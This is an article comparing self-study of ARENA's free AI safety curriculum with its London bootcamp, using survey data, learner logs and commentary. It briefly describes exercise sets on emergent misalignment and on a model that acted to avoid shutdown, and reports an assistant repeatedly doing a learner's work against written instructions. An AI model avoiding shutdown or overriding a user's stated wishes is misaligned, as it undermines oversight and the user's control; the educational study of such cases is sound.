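# ARENA's AI safety engineering course: studying alone compared with joining an in-person cohort

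## What ARENA publishes and what the London bootcamp adds

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It runs a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London, two or three times a year, for about 30 people at a time. It also publishes the exercises and their solutions online for free. The exercises are much the same either way, so someone with a few free months to study at home can reasonably ask what attending in person would add.

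McDougall, who now researches interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) at Google DeepMind, founded the programme. O'Rourke and McDougall's *ARENA 2.0* traces the curriculum to two earlier courses, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) run by the safety research group Redwood Research and a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton. The emphasis on exercises over reading came from MLAB. The second round lasted six weeks from 22 May 2023, in WeWork offices that ARENA shared with SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023) announced that the third round, in January 2024, would be shortened to four weeks and move to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), with a virtual programme alongside it. ARENA has stayed at LISA since.

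### The published course

The exercises fall into five chapters. Chapter 0 covers the fundamentals: how neural networks learn, and PyTorch, the programming library the course uses throughout. Chapter 1 covers transformers, the design behind today's language models, and interpretability. Chapter 2 teaches reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and goes as far as training language models on human feedback. Chapter 3 covers evaluations, which test what a language model can do or tends to do. Chapter 4, Alignment Science, is new in 2026.

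Each set of exercises is a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with code the reader can run. Each notebook has an exercise version with gaps in the code and a solution version with the gaps filled in. *ARENA Tech tips*, zachlipp's guide for a 2024 study group, lists three ways to run the notebooks: Google Colab, Jupyter on one's own machine, or the code editor VS Code. Colab, which needs only a browser, is the simplest to set up.

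The same material is also available as web pages. ARENA used to host these on Streamlit, a tool for building web pages from Python code, and in February 2026 it announced its own site to replace them. The new site has a planner that turns a learner's preferences into a weekly and daily schedule, and a sidebar where learners can ask a language model about the material.

ARENA released three new exercise sets on interpretability with the site, along with the five that make up chapter 4. Each takes a day or two, and most lead the learner through a recent piece of research. One is on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. The learner works with small models that show the effect, and at one point has to work out why an attempt to steer a model by altering its internal activity failed. Another set is about a case in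 which a model acted to avoid being shut down before it had finished a list of tasks, and the learner has to find out whether the model was misaligned or merely confused.

ARENA has also changed its advice on AI help. It used to ask learners to turn off coding assistants, because people come to understand matrix multiplications by writing them out by hand. Now it leans towards telling more people to use language models to get through the material faster and to pick out the exercises that seem worth doing in full. This is particularly relevant to people studying alone, who can now question a model that has been given the exercise text, which is closer to asking a teacher than reading the solution is.

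ARENA set up a Slack group for independent learners, with channels for introductions, for particular chapters and for finding a study group, online or in person. It had over 300 members by the time of O'Rourke and McDougall's 2023 report. ARENA does not expect people studying at home to keep pace with the bootcamp.

### What a learner does: building GPT-2

The set *Transformer from Scratch* opens chapter 1, and ARENA recommends it as preparation for all of the 2026 additions. A study group's guide to the set, arena-in-12-weeks' *Transformers from scratch*, describes two halves. In the first, learners build GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and check the result using the weights (the numbers OpenAI's training produced). In the second, they train a separate, smaller transformer and generate text with it.

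LP, in *Understand Transformers through Tensor Shapes*, has published notes from studying the set alone, and they make the steps easy to follow. GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The small version of the model represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. The learner writes the parts one at a time:

1. **Embedding.** Look up the 768 numbers for each token, from a vocabulary of 50,257, and add a second list that encodes the token's position in the text.
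2. **Layer normalisation.** For each token, subtract the mean of its numbers and divide by their standard deviation, then rescale and shift by learned amounts.
3. **Attention.** This is the part that moves information between tokens. Each of 12 "heads" converts every token into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, blocks any score that would let a token look ahead, and turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to one. Each token then receives a weighted average of the values. In symbols, leaving out the blocking step, the result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, with d = 64.
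4. **Feed-forward layer.** Expand each token's 768 numbers to 3,072, apply a non-linear function, and shrink them back to 768.
5. **Assembly.** Stack 12 blocks of attention and feed-forward layers, and convert the output into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The exercise notebook gives each part as a stub with a description of its inputs and expected outputs. The learner fills in the code and then runs a test. Much of this chapter builds on open material by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. In *GPT-2 From Scratch*, a learner's write-up of Nanda's transformer tutorial, the tests check that each block's internal values match those of a reference copy of GPT-2. Someone who forgets to block attention to later tokens in step 3 still gets an output of the right shape, but the values are wrong and the test fails.

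A failed test shows that something is wrong, but often not where. The exercises include hints to help with this, many of them at places where the exercise writer got stuck when first reproducing the research. The solution comes after the hints, and a learner can open it at any time. If they are studying at home, nobody else will know how long they tried first.

LP finished by checking the whole model. Over 20 steps, LP's GPT-2 and the reference copy chose the same next token every time, and at the last step their scores differed by at most about 0.0001. LP's notes still contain an error that no test would catch. The written formula divides by √d after the softmax, while the code correctly divides before it. A partner reading along might or might not have noticed the error.

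David Quarel, the bootcamp's head teaching assistant, has taught the first half in a one-day workshop called *Build Your Own GPT-2*. Quarel asked for up to eight hours of preparation and warned that the day would be intense.

### The bootcamp at LISA

LISA is a shared office in Shoreditch, east London. ARENA says LISA's tenants include Apollo Research (which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour), the course provider BlueDot Impact, several other training programmes and many individual researchers.

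Round 8.0 ran there from 25 May to 26 June 2026. The first week covered fundamentals and was optional, though only two people skipped it. The next three weeks covered transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and evaluations, one week each, and the last week was for projects. A solo learner can spend a month on chapter 1, but the cohort, which starts together and follows one timetable, moves on after five days.

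According to ARENA's report on the round, the day starts with a lecture on the new topic. Participants then do the exercises through pair programming, in which two people work on one solution, usually with one typing while the other checks and suggests. A pair that gets stuck can call a teaching assistant (TA) through a "summon TA" function in Slack. Quarel was there as head TA in 8.0, with three others in rotation, including McDougall. People eat lunch and dinner together, often with researchers from the other organisations in the building. From the second week on, at least two guest speakers come each week. In 8.0 they included Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research.

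At the end of each day, participants fill in a feedback form that takes about two minutes. ARENA runs their answers about pair programming through an algorithm meant to pair them with the people they work best with. Staff also read the form for complaints and requests. ARENA used the same form and kind of matching in round 7.0.

The work becomes more open-ended as the weeks go on. After the core interpretability exercises, participants choose from many more, with TAs still available to help. In the final week, each participant does a capstone, a small research project that usually starts by reproducing a paper's results. That week is also careers week. In 8.0, ARENA held two careers talks with time for questions and offered one-to-one conversations with former participants who now work in AI safety.

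ARENA pays for reasonable travel to and from London, accommodation, meals and help with visas. It pays no stipend, so participants have to go without up to five weeks' earnings or find the money elsewhere.

### Applications and places

Most applicants do not get a place. ARENA received 571 applications for round 8.0, and 26 people finished. Its figures for offers are inconsistent. The report's summary lists 30, while a later passage has 35 people selected, of whom eight could not come. The later figure matches the 27 who started, one of whom left partway. Round 7.0, in January and February 2026, drew about 370 applications and had 29 participants, four of them carried over from earlier rounds. Applications doubled from about 280 in round 6.0 to 571 in round 8.0, while the number of places hardly changed.

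Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. ARENA looks for people likely to go into AI safety rather than general AI development, and for technical ability, especially in Python. Of the 26 participants in ARENA 8.0, 12 had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 8 already had some experience in AI safety. Because participants are selected, it is risky to compare their progress with that of people who download the notebooks.

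ARENA scheduled a ninth round for 5 October to 6 November 2026, again for around 30 people and with broadly the same structure. The latest round with a published report is 8.0. ARENA says it publishes the course because it had far more applicants than places and believed that many of the people it could not take were able to do the work.

| | Solo study | London bootcamp |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | All chapters, free | The same material, as much as fits in the weeks |
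| Solutions | Open at any time | The same |
| Timetable | The learner's own, with a planner on the site | Full-time, about one topic a week |
| Partner | None, unless the learner finds one, for instance on Slack | Pair programming, with matching by algorithm |
| TA | None; Slack group and language models for questions | In the room, on call through Slack |
| Contacts | Slack group | Cohort, TAs, speakers, former participants, other people at LISA |

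## What participants' surveys show

On the last day of the bootcamp, ARENA asks participants how long they would have needed to learn the same material alone. In round 8.0 the average answer was 9.6 weeks, for material the course covers in four. ARENA has reported a similar estimate for every round since 4.0, which ran in autumn 2024. These estimates are the closest ARENA's figures come to a comparison between the London course and studying at home.

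All 26 people who finished round 8.0 filled in one survey before the course and another on the last day. ARENA asked about the same skills in both so that it could compare the answers. Participants answer most questions with a rating out of 10. For skills, 1 means a complete beginner and 10 a complete expert. Other questions are multiple choice or open-ended. ARENA's staff read the written answers and count how many people mention each recurring theme, and a single answer can count towards several themes. Rounds 5.0 to 7.0 worked in much the same way. In round 4.0, ARENA asked about skills only at the end, so that round has no before-and-after ratings.

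ARENA runs the surveys, sorts the answers and writes the reports. It depends on grants, so it has an interest in good results, but it also publishes complaints and disappointing scores.

### Estimated solo time

The table gives the average estimates in weeks.

| Round | Participants | Fundamentals | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
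| 4.0 (Sept–Oct 2024) | 33 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 10.2 |
| 5.0 (Apr–May 2025) | 28 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
| 6.0 (Sept–Oct 2025) | 27 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 10.8 |
| 7.0 (Jan–Feb 2026) | 29 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 26 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 9.6 |

For ARENA 8.0, participants' estimates of how long the four taught weeks of material would have taken them on their own add up to 2.6 + 2.4 + 3.3 + 1.3 = 9.6 weeks, so they thought they had learned about 2.4 times as fast as they would have alone. In the other rounds the ratio is between 2.3 and 2.7. The sum excludes the capstone week. A solo learner who also spent a week on a project would need 10.6 weeks, compared with five in London, lowering the ratio to about 2.1.

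The total for ARENA 4.0 is lower than the sum of its parts, 10.8. Eight of the 33 participants skipped the fundamentals week, and ARENA probably counted them as needing no time for it, since doing so gives 10.2.

It is unclear how many hours of study participants meant by a week. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a post by a former participant and TA, puts a day at ARENA at 5.5 to 6.5 hours of work. That makes about 30 hours a week. If participants imagined similar weeks at home, 9.6 weeks would be nearly 290 hours. Someone with a job who could study for ten hours a week would need six to seven months.

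The wording of the estimate has also varied. ARENA describes it most exactly in the 4.0 report, as the time needed with its materials but without TAs, lectures or pair programming. In later reports, it mentions only self-study to the same level of proficiency. Participants who imagined having to find textbooks and papers would presumably give higher figures than those who imagined downloading the notebooks. But the totals changed little after 4.0, so the wording may not have mattered much.

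#### Why the subjects differ

Reinforcement learning had the highest estimate in ARENA 8.0. Participants also rated themselves lowest in it at the start, and it involves a lot of mathematics. Several praised the clarity of the lectures and the TAs' knowledge of the subject, though some found the lectures too condensed. Good explanations plausibly save the most time in subjects that learners know least about.

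Evaluations had the lowest estimate, at 1.3 weeks. ARENA accepts that participants could have learned much of this material on their own. They spend much of the week writing programs that call existing language models, which is probably closer to what a competent Python programmer already does. After 4.0, ARENA planned to make the week more challenging, and after 5.0 it again listed the week for improvement, as the section participants felt most able to do by themselves. The estimate has stayed between 1.3 and 1.6 weeks throughout.

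The change in interpretability is harder to explain. It had the highest estimate in each round from 4.0 to 7.0, then fell from 3.2 weeks to 2.4. ARENA notes the fall but gives no reason. If better language models had made it easier to study alone, the estimate for reinforcement learning would probably have fallen too, but it rose. Participants may have covered less material. Some in 8.0 reported getting only about halfway through the week's exercises, and the question is about reaching the same level, not finishing every exercise. The fall may also be due to chance, because with 26 answers, one person saying eight weeks instead of two raises the average by more than 0.2 weeks.

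The estimate for fundamentals rose from 1.6 weeks in ARENA 7.0 to 2.6 in 8.0. Six people skipped the fundamentals week in 7.0, compared with two in 8.0. ARENA's 7.0 data for fundamentals included those six, who probably thought they needed little time for the material.

#### How good a guess is it?

Participants made these estimates after doing the course in London, with a partner and with TAs on call. They had not also done the whole course at home, so they could not check their estimates directly. People tend to underestimate how long work will take them, which would make the true figure higher than 9.6 weeks. But someone who has had a TA nearby for a month may underestimate how far they would have got with the hints, the solutions and a language model, which would make it lower.

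The question also assumes that participants would have finished the course alone. James Hindmarch, who leads the programme, wrote in the comments on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that people generally struggle to work through the materials by themselves. One participant in ARENA 8.0 told ARENA that the course had not made learning much faster, and that its main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn at all. ARENA considers this a key benefit of the in-person course. If it is right, the ratio of 2.4 leaves out an important benefit, because learners who would have given up alone have no solo completion time to report.

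The faster pace also left some participants short of time, whereas a solo learner can take an extra week. Six of the 26 participants in ARENA 8.0 thought the course was too short, mainly because they wanted more time to go back over the material, organise what they had learned or catch up after falling behind. The other 20 thought the length was right. In ARENA 6.0, eight of 27 found the course too short.

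### Self-rated skills

Participants in ARENA 8.0 rated themselves much higher at the end of the course than at the start, both on whole subjects and on particular tasks.

| Skill or task (8.0) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Build a one-layer transformer | 6.6 | 9.2 |
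| Identify a circuit (the parts of a model behind some behaviour) | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Build a PPO agent (a standard reinforcement learning method) | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Design an evaluation | 5.0 | 8.1 |

Participants' self-ratings mostly rose more for particular tasks than for whole subjects. This makes sense because a task like building a transformer has an end point, which a subject like interpretability lacks. After the course, 16 of the 26 participants gave themselves 10 out of 10 for building a one-layer transformer. The average rating before the course was 6.6, so many must already have known a fair amount about it.

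These gains don't measure how much the learner needed to be in London. In every round from 5.0 to 8.0, participants' ratings of their own ability rose more in evaluations than in interpretability or reinforcement learning, yet evaluations was the subject they thought would have taken the least time to study alone. In 8.0, their rating in evaluations rose by 3.6 points, for material they thought would have taken them 1.3 weeks at home. The exercises, which are free, may account for most of that gain.

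The starting ratings are also unreliable. Some ARENA 6.0 participants said they had known too little at the start to see how much they were missing. ARENA agreed that this was a difficult problem and cited the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overrate their ability in it. If participants rate themselves too high at the start, the survey understates how much they learned.

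ARENA responded in 7.0 by adding a question to the final survey about how accurate participants now thought their first ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. In 8.0, most said about right, a significant minority said too low, and two said too high. These answers suggest that the gains in 8.0 are, if anything, slightly overstated, whereas ARENA had worried that they would be understated. However, the answers are also self-ratings, made from memory.

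A test would be better evidence than participants' surveys. After round 2.0, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted measures other than self-report, and suggested judging the capstones on criteria such as depth of understanding, originality and good engineering practice. ARENA's later reports still rely mostly on the surveys. ARENA could build on the coding test it already gives applicants.

### The value of being at LISA

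Participants give their highest ratings to being based at LISA. The average was 8.9 in round 4.0, 9.6 in 5.0, 9.7 in 6.0, 9.9 in 7.0 and 9.4 in 8.0. In 7.0, 26 of 29 people gave it 10 and the other three gave it 9.

Twenty-one of the 26 participants surveyed for ARENA 8.0 gave LISA full marks. Based on the overall average, the other five must have given it about 7 on average. Four participants complained that the office had become crowded enough to affect their concentration. ARENA attributes the crowding to LISA's growing popularity.

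ARENA asked participants how far being at the LISA offices had contributed positively to their experience, but they could have been rating the researchers at lunch, the other participants, the free meals or just having a desk away from home. A study group in a borrowed room would provide only some of these. A good experience also doesn't necessarily mean that participants learned more.

The written answers are more useful on this point. ARENA asks participants to name the most valuable thing they gained. In ARENA 4.0, the most common answer was meeting talented and like-minded people. For later rounds, the table shows the number and percentage of respondents who mentioned each of the three main themes.

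| Round | People who answered | Skills and knowledge | Personal connections | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 23 | 13 (57%) | 9 (39%) | 6 (26%) |
| 6.0 | 26 | 11 (42%) | 14 (54%) | 13 (50%) |
| 7.0 | 29 | 14 (48%) | 12 (41%) | 12 (41%) |
| 8.0 | 26 | 18 (69%) | 12 (46%) | 5 (19%) |

ARENA's own percentages from 6.0 onwards are lower because it divides by the number of mentions rather than the number of people. In 8.0, it reports skills as 18 of 39 mentions, or 46%. ARENA also changed the themes. In 5.0, it counted the ability to keep learning independently as a separate theme, with seven mentions, but it may have put similar answers under confidence in later rounds.

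Connections came first in 4.0 and 6.0, and skills in 5.0, 7.0 and 8.0. I don't think the changes between 5.0 and 7.0 mean much, since only two to four people separate the two themes each time. The lead for skills in 8.0 is larger. That cohort had more people with or working towards doctorates, and its members rated themselves lower on the main subjects at the start than the 7.0 cohort did. They may therefore have had more to learn and less need of reassurance, but this is a guess.

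Connections are the steadier of the two. When ARENA asked what was most valuable, between 39% and 54% of those who answered mentioned the people they met, including a small majority in 6.0. This matters for the choice between London and home because people can get the skills from the notebooks, if more slowly, but are much less likely to meet researchers that way. O'Rourke and McDougall also found that 13 of 16 respondents to the survey after round 2.0 strongly agreed that they had more valuable connections in the field after the course.

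### Jobs

At the end of round 8.0, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months. ARENA says all six had received their offers before the course began. Six more were applying for specific roles, and two of them said this was a direct result of being at ARENA and LISA. Of the rest, eight were looking for jobs in the field, five planned to, and one intended to work where AI safety and biosecurity overlap.

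The earlier figures also include outcomes that did not result from the course. Eight people in 5.0 had confirmed positions, some as doctoral students, but ARENA says that most already held these offers when they arrived and came partly because the course would help them do the work. Four people in 6.0 had offers, a number that includes anyone continuing in a job they already had. For the same cohort, ARENA also reports one part-time job and at least two hiring processes that came out of the course. In 7.0, four people were in hiring processes, one of them as a result of being at ARENA.

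Among the 82 people who took part in rounds 6.0 to 8.0, the reports link one part-time job and at least five hiring processes to the course. These numbers are small, but ARENA counted on the last day, and few people find a job within five weeks of starting a course. ARENA expects to learn more as the applications from 8.0 come in. Four of the 33 participants in 4.0 had full-time jobs by the end of the course. A reader asked in the comments whether the employers were organisations based at LISA, and what would have happened without the course, which a count of jobs can't show.

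After round 2.0, O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact participants about six months later and ask whether the course had helped them get hired. Waiting would let them count more of the jobs participants got, but it would also give participants more time to do other things that might have got them hired.

Participants also become more confident that AI safety is the right field for them. In ARENA 8.0, their average confidence rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, more than in any of the previous four rounds. Some participants become less confident, including two in ARENA 4.0. ARENA counts this as useful too, because they learn early that the field may not suit them. They might have learned this with less effort by trying a few notebooks at home, but they would have learned less about what people in the field are like.

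### No comparison group

ARENA has published no figures that compare people who took the course with similar people who studied alone. In their report on ARENA 2.0, O'Rourke and McDougall acknowledged that it was difficult to measure how much difference the programme made compared with what would have happened otherwise. People can learn the same skills on other programmes or from online material, but they argued that other programmes are hard to get into and that online study is often less rigorous and worse for meeting people. Most participants in that round thought they could not have learned the transformers and interpretability material without ARENA, and rated this 8 out of 10.

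ARENA has made one unpublished comparison between people who attended and people who did not. In the comments on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, Hindmarch wrote that the team had looked at applicants close to the borderline for selection and found that attending affected what they went on to do. Hindmarch added that signalling could explain this, since having ARENA on a CV may persuade other programmes to accept someone, whatever they learned there. The comparison also doesn't show how attending differs from studying alone, because some of those who missed out may never have opened the notebooks.

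The post argues that ARENA works mainly as a signal, because many participants have done AI safety research before they come, and at least four people went on to elite fellowships from ARBOx, a two-week course based on the same exercises. Hindmarch replied that the success of people from ARBOx could just as well show that a structured course makes them better applicants. The post's author thought those four would have had a very good chance anyway, because all these programmes select for similar qualities.

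I find the argument about selection fairly convincing for careers, but less so for the estimates of solo time, which don't depend on what anyone did afterwards. The author doesn't dispute that doing ARENA is better than not doing it, since people there have good support and work much harder than they otherwise would. An organiser of ARBOx, who broadly sided with Hindmarch, warned in the same discussion that self-reports at the end of a programme can be misleading, and said ARBOx was following up with its own participants after six months.

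Selection also makes it hard to apply the 9.6-week figure to other people. A programmer studying at home with less experience than ARENA's participants might need much longer. Someone who has already trained neural networks at work might need less time and might not need the fundamentals.

ARENA turns away hundreds of applicants each round, so it could make a better comparison than any of these. It could choose among borderline applicants by lottery, encourage those not selected to study the notebooks at home, and give both groups the same coding test a few months later.

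## What learners say about studying together and alone

ARENA quotes another participant who doubted that they would have learned "even 10%" of the curriculum by themselves. This is similar to the answer from the participant in round 8.0 who valued structure and motivation over speed, because someone who would have given up after a few days at home would have learned very little.

In first-hand accounts, learners often say how a cohort helped them. Most mention motivation, help from TAs, working with a partner or meeting people in the field.

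### Keeping going

One participant in round 5.0 had already tried the exercises at home, but told ARENA, "my momentum was waning after the first week". They said that in London they got through the curriculum as they had wanted. In round 7.0, one participant told ARENA that they didn't think they "would have succeeded remotely", and another said they had worked harder at the exercises because they attended in person.

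Some of this may come from having a month free, with meals and a timetable provided. Someone who took the same month off and worked in a library would get part of the benefit, but nobody would notice if they stopped turning up. Average daily attendance in round 5.0 was 96%.

Having a partner also makes long days easier. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, a 2025 guide by someone who had just finished the bootcamp, puts pair programming at six to seven hours a day. This is feasible because partners take turns and neither has to concentrate the whole time. The guide warns that some people won't manage such long days alone.

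Most solo learners who publish their progress have done only part of the course. Ziyue Wang's 2023 log, *ARENA learning experience*, gives the hours spent on each chapter.

| Chapter (2023 version) | Hours | What Wang skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 8.7 | Ray tracing, and three parts of the set on backpropagation |
| Transformers and interpretability | 8.0 | Some of the sampling and interpretability exercises |
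| Reinforcement learning | 16.0 | Nothing mentioned |
| Training at scale (no longer a chapter) | 10.0 | Most exercises outside one section |
| Total | 42.7 | |

Wang spent 43 hours on the material, little more than a third of the about 120 hours in the four taught weeks in London. Wang found parts of the interpretability material hard to understand and didn't want to spend much longer on it. A TA might have helped Wang understand those parts, or Wang might have moved on anyway. The log doesn't record how well Wang could do the exercises afterwards, so it can't show that 43 hours is enough to learn the material.

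*I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) describes a more recent attempt. Kaieda started with the optimisation exercises in chapter 0, then built the transformer and did the introduction to interpretability. By August 2026 Kaieda was working on a later set in chapter 1 and had not started chapters 2, 3 or 4. Kaieda planned to continue, and suggests that beginners aim for just the first two sets of chapter 1.

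Neither of them describes giving up, but it is hard to tell from a log whether someone stopped because they had learned what they wanted or because they had lost momentum.

### Getting unstuck

Participants praise the TAs more than any other part of the teaching. In 8.0, one thanked them for patiently going over the maths "again and again", and another said a particular TA would start running when someone had a question. Participants also liked that TAs admitted when they didn't fully understand something.

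Kaieda's account shows where a solo learner can lose time. Kaieda could read the maths but couldn't picture how the code rearranged the numbers. In GPT-2, for example, the learner has to split each token's 768 numbers into 12 lists of 64, one for each attention head. If they get the order of the dimensions wrong, the result can have the right shape but with numbers in the wrong places. Kaieda says they mostly got stuck on shapes like these. Two software packages needed for a later set also failed to install.

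A participant in 5.0 had gaps in the same area, including einops, the library ARENA uses for much of this rearranging, and their partners filled them in. This is the closest match between a bootcamp account and a solo one, and it suggests that much of the help people need is fairly basic. A partner who knows the library can explain it in a few minutes.

The 2025 guide tells solo learners to expect to get stuck more often and for longer. It advises them to use the solutions sparingly, by working out which piece of information is missing, taking only that piece from the solution, and going back to the problem. For routine tasks, such as recording the results of a training run, it is fine to copy the solution and remember how it works. Using the solutions sparingly takes some self-control, and learners also have to know what they are missing, which is often the hard part.

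Studying alone works less well for evaluations. The guide's author found the exercises on building agents (programs in which a language model takes actions) vague, because there are so many ways to build one. Participants in ARENA 8.0 also said that the evaluations exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether they were on track. Participants think evaluations is the quickest subject to learn alone, but a solo learner may find it harder to tell whether they have learned it properly.

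Even with TAs in London, some ARENA 8.0 participants wanted to book one-to-one sessions with them, and some wanted extra explanation in the middle of the hardest days. Around ten of the 26 criticised the morning lectures, mostly because they felt rushed, and a few thought the slides had too much on them. About as many praised the lectures, and one called them the most useful part of the day.

Participants suggested longer lectures with less pair programming, reading the material before a question session, or getting an outline the evening before. Someone studying at home can already read first and take as long as they like, but they don't get the lecturer's explanation. After ARENA 5.0, the organizers planned to record their lectures for people studying this way.

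### Learning from a partner

Participants in ARENA 8.0 disagreed about pair programming more than anything else. Many called it the most valuable format for the course and said they had learned skills from their partners that weren't in the curriculum. One said the exercises would have been "much much harder to do alone". ARENA doesn't report what the others disliked, though its daily form covers pairing.

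One possible reason is that partners often differ in what they know. In *deco's quick takes*, deco describes being the weaker partner at ARBOx, the two-week course in Oxford. deco had mainly been an iOS developer and struggled to remember basic PyTorch, while many of the others had postgraduate or work experience in machine learning. They were patient, and deco thought having someone explain a concept was worth twice as much as struggling with it alone. The published wording is a language model's edit of deco's draft, so the "twice" shouldn't be taken too literally.

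deco's partners may have seen it differently. Explaining something can help the person explaining it, but a day of explaining PyTorch to someone else also leaves less time for the harder exercises. ARENA's participants vary widely in what they know about each topic, so the same thing could easily happen in London.

After attending ARBOx in Oxford, deco spent about four weeks alone on ARENA's fundamentals, which the London cohort covers in one week. Gaps in PyTorch and linear algebra had been deco's main obstacle at ARBOx, and patient partners hadn't removed them. Pairs often skim the reading to finish a notebook in a day. Alone, deco made flashcards, watched videos and did the extra reading. But studying alone also felt isolating to deco, who had been inspired by the 19 other people in Oxford.

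deco is the only one of these learners to describe substantial periods of both kinds of study. For deco, the cohort was better for motivation and for getting through difficult exercises, and solo study was better for learning the basics properly. The order may have mattered, since ARBOx had shown deco which basics were missing.

Pairing also limits what people can study. According to the 2025 guide, everyone in London has to work on roughly the same material at the same pace, because otherwise it's hard to form pairs and hard for TAs to prepare. Someone studying alone can skip whatever doesn't interest them.

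### Meeting people in the field

An ARENA 5.0 participant said they could have gone through the online material alone "with much more effort", so the most valuable parts for them were the connections and discussions. In 8.0, participants said they learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner, and one found that eating with different people made it easier to ask for help. Several valued the evening talks for explaining how organisations work and hire. Some participants in 7.0 said it was the first time they hadn't felt alone in their interest in AI safety.

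In their accounts of studying alone, Wang and Kaieda don't mention meeting any researchers. Kaieda read about former participants' careers on ARENA's website and, despite making good progress alone, hopes to attend the bootcamp in London after finishing the material at home.

Crowding at LISA during ARENA 8.0 made the office noisy, partly because of talks next to the main working area, and one participant had trouble focusing throughout the day. Others liked the bustle. Participants in 8.0 also had a 40-minute commute, and several thought living closer would have helped the group bond. In 7.0, ARENA housed everyone near the office, and participants liked being able to spend time together outside the course.

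### Using an AI assistant as a tutor

Kaieda worked through the exercises with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and could ask it why a solution was correct when the notebooks' hints didn't explain. Kaieda also used it to run experiments that went beyond the exercises, and planned three more articles about them. The article appeared on the blog of Classmethod, which resells Claude, so its praise of Claude Code calls for some caution.

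An AI assistant, such as the one on ARENA's site, can take over answering questions more easily than any other part of a TA's job. A learner at another course provider, quoted in the comments on *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*, liked being able to ask questions without leaving the course platform. But that course is built around a book, and help with understanding a text is different from help with finding a mistake in one's own code.

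An assistant can also do too much. *Claude the Instructor* (2026) describes using Claude to learn dbt, a tool for processing data. The learner had told Claude in writing to teach and to let them make the decisions, but Claude repeatedly built things itself because it took "let's do it" as a request to do the work. The learner had to interrupt and remind it that they learned by doing. A good TA would normally leave the typing to the learner. The temptation to do too much is stronger with ARENA's exercises because an assistant can fill in any gap in the code within seconds.

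*On Learning Mechanistic Interpretability*, an undated post, describes a plan to pair research papers with ARENA exercises and have Claude Code write most of the code. The aim is to find out how much work a learner can hand over and still understand the result. The post doesn't yet report whether this works.

A commenter on the 2025 guide suggests dividing the work more cautiously, with a language model handling plots and recording results while the learner writes the important code by hand. This seems sensible for anyone who wants to understand how the models work. It would also save a solo learner some of the time that a partner would have saved.

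None of these learners says that an assistant kept them going when they wanted to stop. Studying with an assistant also doesn't give them the chance to meet people over lunch. Kaieda, who is the most positive about studying with one, still wants to go to London.

### Doing part of the course

According to the 2025 guide, solo learners probably shouldn't do all the material. The interpretability week alone has about nine days of content, and even in-person participants in London do only some of it. The guide recommends the exercise sets on image-recognition networks, building a transformer, and training language models with human feedback. It suggests skipping ray tracing and training across several GPUs (the chips used to train models).

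It also proposes a test for people who aren't sure whether they can study alone:

1. Do enough of the prerequisites to be able to move on, which will take more than a day.
2. Do the set on image-recognition networks. Anyone who can finish this can probably manage the rest.
3. Build the transformer, to be sure.
4. Look at how long each set took, and decide whether a larger part of the course is worth the time.

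This test takes perhaps a week, and learners find out more about themselves from it than they would from an average in ARENA's surveys. However, it measures ability better than persistence, so the ARENA 5.0 participant whose momentum faded after a week might well have passed. The guide's author also never tried the course alone and already knew much of the theory.

The main argument for doing less of the course is the time it takes. A commenter on the guide pointed out that it has about 20 days of content, so someone who studies one day a week would need 20 weeks. That is a long time to put off starting a project. In *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda advises spending at most a month on the basics, then learning through small research projects of one to five days. Nanda thinks people can learn interpretability on their own, partly because experiments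 give quick feedback.

ARENA's programme lead, Hindmarch, doesn't recommend the bootcamp to everyone. Commenting as JamesH about someone who seemed quite capable of teaching themselves interpretability, Hindmarch said there were probably better ways to use the time if interpretability was the main goal. Hindmarch thought the course could still help with reinforcement learning, evaluations and a supervised project.

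### The proposal for a better ARENA

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* suggests that people study the notebooks before they arrive. Applicants would take an automated test on them. The bootcamp would consist of an optional week on research tools and project management, followed by four one-week research projects mentored by researchers from other programmes.

According to the post, ARENA's exercises are small and have right answers that tests can check, whereas researchers have to decide for themselves which experiment to run and what would count as a good result. Its other argument is that TAs will probably become less useful as language models get better at explaining things. If so, it makes sense to do the exercises at home and save the time together for research.

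Commenters mostly liked the research projects but doubted that people would do the exercises first. One calculated that a disciplined person who did one notebook every two weeks would need most of a year to qualify. Hindmarch expected the projects to be more effective than the current course for people who had done the material, but thought it would be hard to find enough such people. Another commenter thought the plan would shut out talented programmers who don't have time to study alone, and that participants would still need TAs because problems with code can take hours to solve.

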